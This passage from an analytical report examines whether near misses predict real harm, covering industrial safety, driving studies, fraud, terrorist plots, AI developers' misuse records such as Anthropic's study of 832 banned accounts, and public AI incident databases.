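The researchers then compared the causes of 55 potentially fatal events with those of 35 others. Failures in life-saving rules, such as those for working at height, accounted for 42% of the potentially fatal events and none of the others. Human factors unrelated to these rules accounted for 11% of the potentially fatal events and 74% of the others. The researchers concluded that reducing minor injuries in general is unlikely to prevent deaths.

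The contrast is partly built in, because life-saving rules exist only for work that can kill, so a failure to follow one is very unlikely to appear among events that could not have killed anyone. The 55 cases also included both deaths and near misses that might have become deaths, so the study assumes without testing that the two have similar causes. Its practical point still holds despite both objections, because a company that counts a strained back and a fall from a scaffold as one injury each learns little about its risk of a death.

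A study of blood transfusions that Wright reviews compares real and potential harm directly. It found no significant difference in causes between actual events and near misses among those that caused, or could have caused, injury or death, but it did find one among events with no potential for harm. The description of the data is thin, but the result fits a conclusion that Yorio and colleagues cite from a study of 23,000 serious incidents. That study concluded that frequent minor events can reveal the causes of rare severe ones, but only within the same category of hazard. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, US investigators similarly warned regulators not to rely on injury rates to judge the risk of a catastrophe.

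Fewer reported incidents sometimes go with more deaths. Yorio and colleagues cite research on construction in which efforts to bring already low injury numbers close to zero went with a greater likelihood of deaths, perhaps because the pressure led people to hide risks. In commercial aviation, more reported incidents went with fewer deaths. Both results make sense if the counts mostly reflect how willing people are to report.

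### Near-crashes as stand-ins for crashes

Driving researchers can avoid the reporting problem by putting cameras and sensors in cars. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used a study of about 100 cars that recorded 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes. The study counted a near-crash whenever someone had to swerve, brake or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a collision.

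Drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes, with a crash frequency 1.23 times as high for each additional near-crash. This compares drivers with each other and doesn't show that a rise in one driver's near-crashes comes before a crash.

The biggest difference was how often drivers reacted at the last moment, which they did in 95% of near-crashes and 66% of crashes. In conflicts with the vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. This is partly because a near-crash, by definition, requires somebody to take evasive action. If a driver looking at a phone drifts across the road and misses a tree by luck, that doesn't count as a near-crash, even though it may be the event most like a crash.

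Guo and colleagues still consider near-crashes useful, because adding them to the crashes makes estimates of risk much more precise. Including them also makes the estimates consistently too low. For example, if using a phone tripled the rate of crashes but only doubled the rate of near-crashes, the combined estimate would be close to a doubling, because near-crashes make up 92% of the combined events. A low but precise estimate is acceptable for a researcher who wants to know whether phones are dangerous, but not for an insurer who wants the base rate of crashes.

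*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) improves on this approach by rating the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a larger study. It finds them a practical substitute for crashes at moderate and high severity, but leaves the most extreme crashes to future research. A substitute would be most valuable for those crashes because they are the rarest.

Even a good substitute measure may need a different conversion rate in each place. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared crash rates with hard braking, recorded through Google's Android Auto, on more than 165,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. Roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both states. But the coefficient linking the two was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California, so an analyst who applied Virginia's figure to California would badly overstate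 the effect. The crash records also predate the 2025 braking data, so despite the paper's title, the result shows that dangerous roads stay dangerous rather than that hard braking can be used to forecast crashes.

### Eighty-five close encounters over Washington

On 29 January 2025 an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport, near Washington, collided with an army helicopter, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, examined the records for October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

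Near-miss data are rarely this good. Sensors recorded the near misses, so the data did not depend on voluntary reports, and the near misses involved the same hazard as the eventual accident. The cause was also visible on a map. A helicopter at the highest altitude its route allowed could pass only about 75 feet below an airliner descending towards one of the runways. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that the Federal Aviation Administration could have used the data at any time to recognise the problem.

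Hindsight makes the 85 cases look more conclusive than they were. An analyst in 2024 would have needed figures from similar airports to know whether 85 was high. The larger count of 15,214 encounters would have helped little, because most were much less dangerous and a busy airport will always have many of that kind. But 85 close encounters, more than two a month, were enough to justify looking at the map.

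People fail to act on such records partly because near misses end well. Dillon and Tinsley, who define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert failure, tested this in their 2008 experiments. In one, students, NASA staff and contractors judged a manager who had skipped checks on a possible design flaw in a spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in some, failed in some, and escaped failure only by luck in others. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one.

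In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive it through a dust storm or wait. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive. They felt safer, even though the instructions stated the odds of damage and the earlier luck was therefore no reason to expect a safer drive. When the odds are unknown, surviving a danger can be a good reason to think it smaller than one feared.

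A company that has narrowly avoided a fraud is likely to react the same way. When a bank holds a payment at the last minute, the company's finance office may conclude that its defences work, although a cloned voice has just fooled its staff. Near misses could then *raise* the chance of a later harm by making people careless, and the two would be correlated even without a shared cause.

### What changes when someone is trying to cause harm

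Accident researchers can treat near misses and harms as results of the same hazard partly because a hazard, such as a loose rock in a tunnel, stays the same until someone changes it. An offender looks for easier targets, learns from failure and tries again, and each of these weakens the link between near misses and later harm.

First, criminals can change their method when a defence improves. In the invented year of voice-clone fraud, 400 calls reached an employee and 40 ended in theft, a success rate of 10%. If the companies studied their near misses and started ringing executives back before paying, and this cut the rate to 1%, a forecast based on accident research would be 4 thefts the following year. But if the fraudsters sent 400 fake invoices instead, and 6% of those succeeded, there would be 24 thefts. A company that counted only suspicious calls would see them fall to zero and think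 it had solved the problem.

Persistence matters even more. Suppose each attempt has a 4% chance of success, and each failure has a chance c of putting the fraudster out of business, through arrest or discouragement. If the fraudster otherwise keeps trying until one attempt works, the chance of eventual success is

0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.96 × c)

If half of all failures end a fraudster's career, only 8% of fraudsters ever succeed, but if only 5% of failures do, 45% of fraudsters succeed. A record of failed attempts looks the same in both cases unless it includes what happened to the fraudster afterwards. The formula also assumes that the fraudster learns nothing from failing. If each failure reveals which script made the employee suspicious, the chance of success will rise from one attempt to the next.

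Defenders also respond to offenders. In a mine, a weak roof causes more near misses and more injuries, whereas better fraud screening increases near misses and reduces harms, as in the British bank figures.

### What foiled plots reveal

Some of the best records of deliberate harm that didn't happen cover terrorist plots. Of the 121 jihadist-linked plots in START's US dataset, only about seven failed without anyone foiling them, for reasons such as a bomb that did not explode.

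Few of these plots were clearly near misses by Dillon and Tinsley's definition. The ratio of foiled to successful plots depends on police work as well as on the threat. If the authorities halved their surveillance and the number of plotters stayed the same, fewer plots would be foiled and more would succeed, but anyone who used foiled plots as a warning would expect fewer attacks.

The plots that police discover may also differ from the ones they miss. A plotter who asks several strangers for help with a bomb is more likely to meet an informant than one who acts alone with a knife. Foiled plots would then mostly involve ambitious and careless offenders, while successful attacks would come from people with simpler plans who drew less attention. The railway study had a similar problem because its near misses included those that staff chose to report, but train drivers were not trying to avoid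 discovery.

Hegghammer and Ketchley found that the same research design can give different results for terrorist plots and for attacks. This is the nearest equivalent to a test of the common-cause hypothesis for terrorism, because if plots and attacks had the same causes, the same factors should predict both. Plots may still be useful as a warning, but an analyst can't assume that whatever drives plots also drives attacks.

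### The case for studying late failures

Late-stage failures still reveal what an offender wants and can do, which is hard to learn in any other way. In December 2009 a passenger tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with explosives in his underwear, but the device failed to detonate properly. Ten months later al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, the group behind the attempt, sent bombs by air freight inside printer cartridges. The authorities found them after a tip from Saudi intelligence.

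Someone who treated the first attempt like an industrial near miss would have concentrated on passenger screening, the barrier that failed. Better passenger screening would not have stopped the printers. But the attempt had also shown that the group wanted to destroy aircraft, could make a bomb that got through airport security and had people willing to use it. All of that was still true ten months later. This is one case, chosen with hindsight, and many failed plots are not followed by another. Still, it suggests that near misses in crime are better evidence of the offender's aims and abilities than of the next method of attack.

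The same reasoning applies to a payment that a bank holds at the last minute. By then the fraudster has cloned a voice well enough to fool an employee, found out who can authorise a transfer and opened an account to receive the money. A request that the cloning service refused is not evidence that the person had done any of this. The safety studies support this distinction, since near misses were most informative when they involved the same hazard as the serious accident and could have been as bad. Nuclear regulators account for this by weighting near misses by how close they came to a serious accident, but for crime the weight should also depend on whether the offender is still free and can easily repeat the method.

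Accident research also applies less well to crime the more the offender adapts. A worm that tries the same password on every device it finds behaves much like a physical hazard, and blocking that password removes the danger until someone rewrites the code. At the other extreme, a fraudster reads a bank's refusal message and changes their story. AI could make some automated attacks more adaptive, because an agent can change its approach after each failure without anyone rewriting it.

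Banks could test directly whether near misses predict fraud, as Yorio and Moore did for deaths in mines. They would follow several thousand companies for a few years and check whether those with more held payments in one year lost more money to fraud in the next, after allowing for the number and value of their payments. They would also need to check whether held payments at a given company rose before it lost money, since a difference between companies may only show that fraudsters prefer some targets.

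## AI developers' records of misuse

AI developers' records could give earlier warning of fraud than bank records, because a developer sees a fraud near its beginning, when somebody asks for a voice, a script or a piece of code, while a bank usually sees it near the end, when somebody orders a payment. This holds only if what people ask for is a reasonable guide to what they go on to do.

### What a developer sees and misses

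A developer that runs its own model can log each request, the model's answer or refusal, and the account behind it. Sometimes it also learns what happened next. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which the scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports on each target, including how much money to demand at the end. Their messages suggested that they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. Many of those victims may never have complained to anyone, so a developer can occasionally see harms that fraud statistics miss. But OpenAI could not verify the scammers' figures, and the scammers had reason to exaggerate them when reporting to their bosses.

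More often, the developer can see the request but not what happened afterward. In another case, accounts that probably belonged to users in China drafted emails offering US officials paid consulting work, and OpenAI could not tell whether anyone sent them. In the invented voice-clone fraud, the cloning service would likewise know that it had supplied a voice but not whether anyone called the employee.

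Refusals are even harder to interpret. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. If the user hadn't come back, OpenAI's records would have shown only a stopped attempt.

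People whose requests are refused by one model can try a rival developer's, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machine without a developer seeing the requests. The user in the Japanese case described operations that relied on locally run models, especially Chinese ones. Attackers can also disguise their activity in a developer's own records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which made the activity look like the customers' own.

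Each of these gaps probably hides careful offenders better than careless ones. The recorded cases, like foiled terrorist plots, may therefore differ from the ones that matter most.

### 832 banned accounts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has systematically analysed part of its records. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers matched the techniques described in a summary of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that security teams share. The catalogue has 14 "tactics", such as avoiding detection or stealing data, each covering many techniques.

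The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic banned for this kind of activity. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to map, so an account used for one suspicious request and then abandoned would probably not qualify. The study is therefore a better guide to the ways committed attackers use Claude than to the number of people who try to misuse it.

The researchers recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. That is an average of 16.7 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so each observation seems to mean that an account used a technique at least once, not that it attempted a separate attack. Someone who wrote malware once would add about as much to the total as someone who wrote it every day for a month.

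Most of the activity was preparation. About 67% of accounts used Claude to develop malware, and 84% used it for some method of avoiding detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for "lateral movement", which means moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

### Adding up a risk score

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score out of 100, made up of three parts:

- **Threat**, up to 35 points, covers the actor: how clear the intent was, how skilled the person seemed and how they tried to avoid detection. Claude itself grades the skill from the person's prompts and use of tools.
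- **Vulnerability**, up to 35 points, covers the model's contribution: how far it could enable the harm, and whether the person used an interface that can automate actions.
- **Impact**, up to 30 points, covers the actual or potential consequences, as judged by software classifiers and investigators.

Computer security experts usually calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact. If any of them is zero, so is the risk, because an attack that lacks an essential element will fail. Guru and colleagues add the parts instead, so that a case still gets a score when one part is missing or unclear. One of their examples is an actor with obvious malicious intent who has used Claude to build working malware but has no known victim.

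The table shows that case scored both ways, with invented points. The multiplied score uses each part's points as a fraction of its maximum, so the first product is 28/35 × 30/35 × 0/30 = 0.

| Invented account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working malware, no known victim | 28 | 30 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| The same malware, with a 10% chance of causing the maximum impact | 28 | 30 | 3 | 61 | 7 |
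| A less skilled attacker with a confirmed victim | 20 | 20 | 18 | 58 | 20 |

A product of zero is clearly wrong for the first account. Developers rarely see victims, so the lack of a known victim is weak evidence that there isn't one, and an investigator who ignored this account could miss an attack in preparation. The account's sum of 58 is well above the study's average of 46.8.

The second row shows that the zero came from treating an unknown impact as no impact, not from multiplying. An analyst can avoid this by estimating the chance of harm. If that chance doubled to 20%, the product would double to 14, as expected harm should, but the sum would rise only from 61 to 64. Adding also gives the first and third accounts the same score, although one has hurt somebody and the other may never do so.

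The additive score is thus reasonable for its intended purpose, deciding which accounts to investigate first. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. An insurer could not add up the scores of 832 accounts to get an expected loss, because an expected loss depends on the probability that an attack succeeds and the amount of money lost, and the score includes neither.

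### Why the share of riskier accounts rose

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second. If each half contained about 416 accounts, the rise would be between 16 and 29 percentage points after allowing for sampling error, so chance can't account for it.

A change in detection might account for some of it, and Guru and colleagues allow that better detection may have contributed. It could do so only by favouring riskier accounts. If Anthropic had become twice as good at finding every kind of account, it would have found twice as many at each level of risk, and the share would have stayed the same. In terms of odds, meaning the number of riskier accounts for each low-risk one,

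recorded odds = true odds × (detection of riskier accounts ÷ detection of low-risk accounts)

Detection here means noticing an account, banning it and documenting it well enough to include in the study. The recorded odds rose from 0.335 ÷ 0.665 = 0.50 to 0.561 ÷ 0.439 = 1.28. For detection to explain the whole rise, the ratio in brackets would have had to grow by a factor of about 2.5 between the two halves. If it had grown by a factor of 1.5, the share would have risen from 33.5% to 43%, leaving more than half of the rise to 56.1% unexplained.

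A 2.5-fold change in half a year seems large, but possible for a company that was building new detection tools at the time. Guru and colleagues also point to changes in what people asked for. Requests for help finding accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9% and requests for automated data theft by 6.2%, while requests for help developing malware and other tools fell by 12% and phishing requests by 8.6%. These figures don't depend on the risk score, but a classifier that improved at spotting activity inside networks would produce the same pattern, because the figures cover only the people Anthropic caught.

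The changes are also modest compared with the 1.7-fold rise in the share of riskier accounts, so the score seems to have changed more than the behaviour did. According to the study, the most common techniques hardly changed over the year, and early-stage work predominated throughout.

One reason could be that Claude became more capable, because the vulnerability part of the score depends on how far the model can enable the harm. The same request could then score higher. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of 10 points, an average rise of 6 points is enough to move the share above the threshold from 33.5% to 56.1%. An increase of this kind could still mean more danger, since a more capable model would raise the success probability in the basic identity, but it would not mean that more dangerous people had started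 using Claude.

The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that investigators documented later accounts more thoroughly and so found more to score.

"Medium or higher" also sounds more alarming than it is. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the accounts in an overlapping dataset were rated high or critical risk, so nearly all of the movement must have been from low to medium.

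A rising share doesn't establish that the number of riskier actors also rose, although Guru and colleagues conclude that it did. Suppose investigators documented 400 accounts in one half, of which 134 were medium risk or higher, and 250 in the next, of which 140 were. The share would rise from 33.5% to 56% with only six more risky accounts. To show that the number grew, Anthropic would need the count for each half and some measure of how hard it looked for misuse.

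The next comparison will be harder to interpret because Anthropic has used these results to retune its classifiers towards the highest-risk accounts. Those accounts should make up a larger share of detected accounts even if attackers' behaviour stays the same.

### How many techniques, and how far in

Security teams have traditionally taken the use of many techniques as a sign of a dangerous attacker. In the Anthropic data, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques explained about 7% of the variation in scores. AI may have weakened the link between the number of techniques attackers use and their skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

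Using Claude inside a victim's network was a better sign of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, about 10 points above the rest. Some other techniques that attackers use after breaking in, such as copying stored passwords, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because one result is a correlation and the other is a difference between averages. Assuming a standard deviation of 10 points again, the correlation between lateral movement and the score would be about 0.25, no higher than for the number of techniques. Lateral movement can't explain much of the variation among all 832 accounts because only 54 attempted it. Knowing that an account attempted it may still be very useful to an investigator reviewing that account.

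This is tentative support for counting late-stage near misses ahead of raw attempts, which would fit nuclear regulators' practice of weighting events by how close they came to an accident. The outcome is Anthropic's own score, and nobody has checked whether the accounts with high scores went on to do more harm. The score's design also accounts for part of the result. Its impact component should be higher for someone already inside a company's network than for someone writing code at home, because the actual or potential consequences are more serious. That component is worth up to 30 points, easily enough to produce a 10-point gap.

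Guru and colleagues did test for circularity with skill by removing skill from the score. The ranking of accounts barely changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between the old and new rankings. The equivalent test for lateral movement would be to remove impact from the score and check whether the gap remains.

The number of techniques also doesn't measure the number of attempts. A fraudster who sends a million identical phishing emails uses one or two techniques, while a student working through a hacking course might use thirty. The weak correlation shows that the variety of techniques is a poor guide to the score, but it doesn't show whether the number of attempts is a better one.

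These accounts are also hard to treat as near misses because Anthropic's records show the stage at which someone used Claude, which may not be the stage the attack reached. An experienced hacker might ask for help with a piece of malware and then do everything inside the network by hand. That account would look like early preparation, even if the attack succeeded the following week. In the late-stage accounts, an attacker who is moving around a victim's network has already got past its defences and may have taken data, so some of the 54 are probably completed harms.

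Researchers would have to follow the accounts over time to find out which ones lead to harm. Suppose they matched all 832 to later reports from victims, and found that 20% of the 54 accounts with lateral movement had caused a known breach, compared with 3% of the other 778. The accounts with lateral movement would be nearly seven times as likely to have caused a breach, but they would have caused only about 11 of the 34 breaches. A developer with time to investigate only a few accounts should start with the 54, but an estimate of total harm would have to include the rest.

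Bans would complicate such a study. If Anthropic bans the most dangerous accounts fastest, it will stop some attacks, and those accounts will look less harmful than they would have been without the bans. The researchers would need to adjust for how long each account stayed open.

### Verizon's reading of much the same data

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the US telecoms company, has a section on how attackers use AI. The data came from Anthropic, so the results are not independent confirmation of Anthropic's own. Munera describes 793 actors whom Anthropic had sanctioned between March 2025 and February 2026, and Guru and colleagues say that they supplied Verizon with 11 of the 12 months of data in their own study. Given this overlap, it is unsurprising that Verizon's median of 15 techniques per actor is close to Anthropic's 16.

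Verizon also measured novelty. For each technique that an actor used to develop malware or tools with AI, its analysts counted how many known pieces of malware already did the same thing. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none.

This evidence about escalation suggests that AI was helping people carry out familiar attacks and was rarely producing a new kind of harm. That help could increase the number of attempts or their chance of success. Defenders would already know how to detect most of the methods involved.

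However, the measure can't register every kind of novelty, because it starts from a catalogue of known techniques. All 13,873 of Anthropic's observations fitted into it, but Guru and colleagues point out that the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that links many steps together and decides for itself what to do next. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 did this and received the maximum score of 100, yet it would have looked ordinary if judged only by its 30 techniques, which were fewer than several low-risk accounts had used.

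The finding may also be out of date, because the data end in February 2026, before the release of much more capable models. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* quotes the report's warning that its assessment might be obsolete by publication.

Unlike Anthropic, Verizon has a large record of completed harms. The same report covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches. If analysts could match banned accounts to those breaches, they could begin to estimate how often each kind of account leads to harm. The breach data are anonymised, so someone would have to do the matching before the names were removed.

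### How far an influence operation spreads

Outcomes are easier to observe when the misuse produces something public. An influence operation publishes through fake accounts or fake news sites to sway opinion, so investigators can search for the model-written text and see who read it. OpenAI rates these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 by how far their material spreads. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond its own accounts, while a Category 4 operation has reached the mainstream media.

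OpenAI rated two operations in its February 2026 report at the low end of Category 4. One defended an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and the other promoted Russian interests in Africa. Neither had much success on social media, and typical Facebook posts from the Argentine operation drew fewer than ten reactions. They reached Category 4 because news websites published some of their articles. By contrast, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) puts the activity it describes in Category 1 because most posts had little or no visible response.

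Outsiders can check the scale's ratings against what appeared online, which is an advantage over Anthropic's risk score. But the scale measures reach, and a reader who sees an article may not believe it. The rating also depends on the furthest point an operation reached, so a single article on a regional news site can raise the rating of a campaign that almost everyone ignored.

OpenAI's cases also suggest that the volume of AI-generated material may not predict its effect. In an operation linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, some posts had tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch had almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular than others. The number of established accounts the operation controlled might therefore have been a better guide to its reach than the number of posts it generated.

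OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and a few cases can't show a trend, so the two reports don't show that influence operations became less effective between February and June. Anthropic says that its September 2026 report presents its most notable and novel cases, and warns that they aren't typical misuse. Such collections can establish that something has happened, such as an operation continuing after a refusal, but the number of cases in them depends as much on an editor's choice as on the amount of misuse.

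### Why ban totals follow spending on detection

Totals of banned accounts avoid that kind of selection because they include every case. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. That total covers breaches of any of the company's policies, including its rule against using Claude from unsupported countries, so a student who disguises their location to get help with an essay counts the same as an extortionist. If 1% of the bans were for crime, that would be 14,500 accounts in six months, compared with the 832 in the year-long study.

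Some of the bans were mistakes, but the published figures don't show how many. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, which is 3.3% of appeals and 0.1% of all bans. The true error rate could be well above 0.1%, because there were fewer than four appeals for every 100 bans, and people wrongly banned from a free account may not bother to appeal.

A more basic problem is that the developer largely determines how likely it is to detect misuse. If it hires more investigators or buys better classifiers, bans will rise even if users behave as before, and if it cuts the budget the year after, misuse will appear to fall.

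Faster detection has a similar effect when people open new accounts after a ban. An offender who wants to use a service for 60 days, and loses each account after 20, will go through three accounts. If the developer detects and bans each account after 5 days instead, the same person will go through twelve. Bans per offender quadruple, even though the offender has less time to do damage with each account, so a rise in bans could accompany a fall in harm.

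Spending on safeguards can also reduce the number of bans. Guru and colleagues describe new safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models that block some prohibited requests, such as help with ransomware, as they arrive. Someone who gives up after a block may never do enough to be banned. A better-protected service could therefore report more bans or fewer, depending on how it spends the money.

Data retention rules also affect how much misuse developers detect. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, Anthropic now requires 30 days of data retention for queries to its Fable model so that it can detect misuse. Investigators who can look back over a month should find patterns that no single request would reveal. A rise in detected misuse after such a change would therefore be weak evidence that users were misusing the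 model more.

Ban totals mean little without a measure of how much AI is used, because use is growing. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. The number of active accounts would be a better measure of use than spending, since one large company can spend more than thousands of individuals.

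Developers could remove much of this ambiguity by publishing the number of bans for each reason, the number of active accounts, and the dates of major changes to their detection systems. They could also audit a random sample of accounts every quarter, using the same method each time. An audit that found 20 criminal accounts among 10,000 would put the true rate between about 0.12% and 0.31%, which is usually precise enough to notice if the rate doubled. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 80% of AI deployments depend on three providers, so audits at a handful of companies could cover most commercial use. The audits would still miss anyone running an open-weight model at home, and a developer that became very good at catching criminals might drive more of them to those models.

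## Public AI incident databases and reporting rules

AI developers keep most of what they know about misuse private, so outsiders often turn to public incident databases. These collect events from news stories, court cases and security reports. An event has to pass several filters before it appears in a database, and very few do.

### Six filters between a crime and a database entry

Suppose the company in the hypothetical voice-clone fraud pays €200,000 and never gets it back. For the case to enter a public incident database, someone must first notice the theft and then work out that the voice was synthetic. The company, its bank or the police must record this, and one of them must make the case public, usually by telling a journalist. The database's editors or software must then find the story, and the event must meet the database's inclusion rules.

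The table gives invented pass rates for the theft and for the same call when the employee hangs up. Each rate applies only to cases that passed the filter above, so the overall rate is the product of all six.

| Filter | Theft | Employee hangs up |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: somebody realises it was fraud | 90% | 50% |
| Attribution: somebody establishes that AI was involved | 30% | 20% |
| Recording: somebody writes this down | 80% | 20% |
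| Disclosure: the case becomes public | 10% | 2% |
| Capture: the database finds it | 30% | 30% |
| Scope: the database's rules admit it | 90% | 50% |
| All six | 0.58% | 0.006% |

The invented year had 40 thefts and 360 near misses, or nine near misses for every theft. If there were a hundred times as many of each, the database would have about 23 thefts and 2 near misses, or about eleven thefts for every near miss.

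Near misses are recorded least often because they have no victim to complain. An employee who hangs up on a scam call has no loss to claim from an insurer and little reason to call the police, and no court will hear the case. Even people with a complaint seldom take it to the authorities. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency only 10%.

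Because the rates multiply, small improvements in each can greatly increase the number of entries. If all six rose by a tenth, there would be 77% more entries even with no increase in crime.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, which relies on human editors, recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. An increase of less than 8% in each of the six pass rates would explain the whole rise. Stanford HAI notes that manual review produces better records but slows additions, and that coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent events.

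The totals also keep growing after the year ends. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the database's periodic review, lists 148 incidents that editors added between May and July 2026. At least 37 of them happened in 2025, enough to raise Stanford HAI's total for that year by a tenth. Another, a £140,000 loss to a cryptocurrency scam, is dated 2020.

Counting incidents by when editors added them gives a different series. The incident numbers in that review and in Atherton's roundups of November 2025 and February 2026 imply that editors added 101, 108, 109 and 148 incidents in successive quarters, or 466 in the year to July 2026. These counts partly reflect how much work the editors did.

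Atherton groups the 148 additions by theme. Scams and fraud account for 27, influence operations for 25 and synthetic sexual imagery for 12. Together these make up 43%, a rough estimate of the share that is misuse. The influence group includes a few cases in which chatbots misjudged genuine images, and other groups include some misuse, such as an extortion attack on a cloud account.

Misuse appears to account for a growing share of recorded incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the proportion of incidents caused intentionally has risen every year since 2021, as has the proportion involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. This could reflect more crime or more interest in deepfakes among journalists. A language model classifies the incidents, and the repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study to check whether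 such models classify incidents as consistently as experts do.

Atherton warns readers not to treat clusters of entries as measures of frequency. Of the 25 influence operations, 14 concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and searched local coverage for earlier cases. Without that search, the category might have had only 11 entries, less than half the number for fraud.

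Entries also vary enormously in scale. One of the 27 fraud entries is a $13,000 extortion call that imitated a man's daughter, and another is a software platform used by scam networks and linked to $75 million in proceeds. Few entries describe failed frauds. In one that does, scammers impersonated the chief executive of Veriff, which sells identity checks and so has a commercial reason to publicise deepfakes.

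At 27 fraud entries a quarter, the database would add about 108 a year worldwide, or roughly one for every 200 AI-related complaints the FBI received in 2025.

### The OECD monitor

The OECD monitor records far more events than the AI Incident Database because software gathers and labels its stories, which come from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. That average is about eleven times the AI Incident Database's monthly average for 2025.

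By mid-September 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards. According to its web page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) similarly tracks the share of coverage for each of 14 themes, such as cyberattacks and synthetic media.

Measuring incidents as a share of all AI news removes some of the effect of growing media interest, but that share isn't a rate of harm. If reported incidents rose by half while all AI news doubled, the share would fall by a quarter. The extra news might be about stock prices or new data centres, which don't affect how often criminals use AI.

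The monitor's total is a poor guide to the number of near misses. Of sixteen entries from the first half of September 2026, the software labelled eight as hazards, but only one of those eight was an attempt at misuse. In that case, police in Argentina raided the home of a teenager who had used ChatGPT to plan a school attack. The other seven included a bank chief executive's warning about job losses and a debate over whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin.

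The eight incidents have problems too. One has a headline about Anthropic blocking malicious use of its models, and another, dated a day later, seems to draw on the same announcement. A third combines a security breach by OpenAI's agents with an unrelated copyright lawsuit. A gang in Taiwan used AI voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, and this counts as a single incident.

### The Agent Incident Registry

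*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) focuses on AI agents and related systems. The team searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record quotes its source. The registry also notes separately how an event came to light and whether it hurt anyone.

| How the event came to light | Records | Caused real harm |
|---|---|---|
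| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The first row, which covers misuse, is consistent with what the six filters would produce. Harmful attacks outnumber harmless ones by 92 to 18. In START's data on jihadist plots, which include failed plots, only a small minority succeeded. People who attack AI agents are unlikely to be that much more successful. More probably, most of their failures never become public.

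Overall, 38% of the records involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues attribute this figure mainly to the mix of sources, so it doesn't measure the chance that an agent incident causes harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved harm. One website supplied 75 of those records, and excluding them raises the share to 31%.

Kumar and colleagues rule out using the registry to estimate failure rates, because it is a selection of public disclosures and doesn't measure how many agents are in use. They also exclude deepfakes, so the registry would omit the voice-clone theft however much publicity the theft received.

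### Correcting for delay, exposure and attention

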